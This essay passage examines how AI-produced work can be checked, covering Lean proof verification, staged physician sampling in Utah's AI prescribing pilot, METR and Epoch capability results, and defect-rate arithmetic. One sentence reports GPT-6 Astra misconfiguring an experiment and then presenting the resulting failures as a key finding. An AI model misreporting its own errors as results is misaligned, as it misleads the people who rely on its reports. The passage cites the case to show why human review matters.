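In mathematics, a computer can check AI-written work far more reliably. A mathematician or an AI system writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The program rejects the proof if even one step in a million is invalid. This check doesn't depend on understanding the idea or trusting whoever wrote it.

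*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version in the proof assistant Lean was ready the next day. Experts can take months to check a long proof by hand, so in this case checking nearly kept pace with production.

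A person still has to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's ordinary subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0. A statement that relies on this subtraction could mean something different from what its author intended, and even a flawless proof would then prove the wrong thing. Someone also has to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, and Lean can list the assumptions it uses.

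Checking a theorem's statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) describes a physics result whose written proof is 1,147 pages long. Physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the written proof was still unreleased.

Programmers can use the same method to prove that a program meets its specification, but most office work has no complete specification. A programmer could correctly prove that the music school's script charges once for every calendar entry, and the script would still charge eighteen families twice.

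### Sampling in Utah's prescribing pilot

When checking everything takes too long, an organisation can begin by checking every item and move to samples as evidence builds up. A pilot in Utah does this with an AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It began on 5 October 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review described the arrangement in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*:

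1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment, but the physician can still correct the prescription. In the third, most mistakes will reach patients without any physician seeing them.

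Finding no errors in the early stages would rule out a high error rate but not a low one. If 3% of prescriptions were wrong, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no errors among 100 patients. With 500 patients, the chance would be the same if 0.6% of prescriptions, or about one in 170, were wrong. These figures assume that the physician recognises every wrong prescription.

To see what the weekly sample could detect, consider a hypothetical week in which the system writes 200 prescriptions and the physician checks 20 at random.

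| Share of prescriptions that are wrong | Wrong prescriptions per week | Chance that the sample contains one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 99% |
| 5% | 10 | 66% |
| 1% | 2 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 2% |

The sample would reveal a sudden breakdown within a week. At an error rate of 1%, it would take about five weeks on average to include a wrong prescription, and by then the system would have written about ten wrong ones. At 0.1%, it would take about a year. Checking some prescriptions that look risky would catch some errors sooner, but the physician would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

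Sampling mainly measures the defect rate. It leaves nine out of ten wrong prescriptions in place unless the physician goes back and looks for similar ones. The pilot's other safeguard, which restricts the AI system to a short list of topical treatments, is therefore just as important. It limits the harm a wrong choice can do. The early record would also be less useful for predicting errors if the company changed the model or began treating different patients.

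### Would better models solve the problem?

Models that make fewer mistakes create less rework, and models are improving quickly. METR measures this improvement with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

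A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on about half of tasks of that length, so its defect rate on them is about 50%. The rate should fall if users keep giving a better model the same tasks, but it may not fall if they keep giving it longer ones.

Hong's results, published three days earlier, look much less impressive. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task tested. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, where 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index did not predict this difference.

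The two results can both be true because they cover different kinds of work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to reviewing a report than to passing a software test. Within a year, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, so they are improving at this kind of work too.

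In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths that benchmark results imply with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

An earlier round of Epoch's test shows why the remaining errors can be hard for a novice to spot. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, then had one attempt at each of 11 tasks without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A reader who didn't know how to run such an experiment could easily believe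 that finding.

Epoch's test makes progress look slower in one respect, because if researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, the models will keep failing those that remain. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports progress in paid freelance work as well, with the best AI agent now matching or beating a professional's work on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5%. Someone would still have to notice that the agent's work was worse on the other 84.2%.

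#### Fewer errors per item, more errors in total

Even a large fall in the defect rate does not guarantee less rework. If N is the number of items, the total time spent on escaped defects is:

H = N · p · (1 − d) · k

The other letters mean the same as in the earlier formula. In this invented example, a new model makes one-fifth as many mistakes per item as the old one.

| | Items (N) | Defect rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Escaped defects |
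|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, careful checking | 100 | 10% | 80% | 2 |
| New model, careful checking | 200 | 2% | 80% | 0.8 |
| New model, no checking | 200 | 2% | 0 | 4 |
| New model, no checking, more work | 1,000 | 2% | 0 | 20 |

With careful checking, users produce twice as much work with fewer than half as many escaped defects. If they stop checking, escaped defects double even though the model is five times as accurate. If they also produce ten times as much work as before, escaped defects rise tenfold.

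More escaped defects may still be worth accepting. In the third row, 2% of finished items are defective, as with the old model, and users get twice as many items and do no checking. But the people who handle complaints have twice as much work. If users also trust the new model with more important tasks, so that k doubles, the time spent on escaped defects is four times what it was with the old model.

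Better models should also be better reviewers, but when mistakes are rare, a larger share of a reviewer's alarms are false. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of faulty reports and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. When 10 reports in 100 are faulty, it raises about 12 alarms, and eight are right. When only one in 100 is faulty, it raises about six alarms, and usually no more than one is right. People who receive mostly false alarms may start ignoring them, so the reviewer's false-alarm rate has to fall as the model writing the reports improves.
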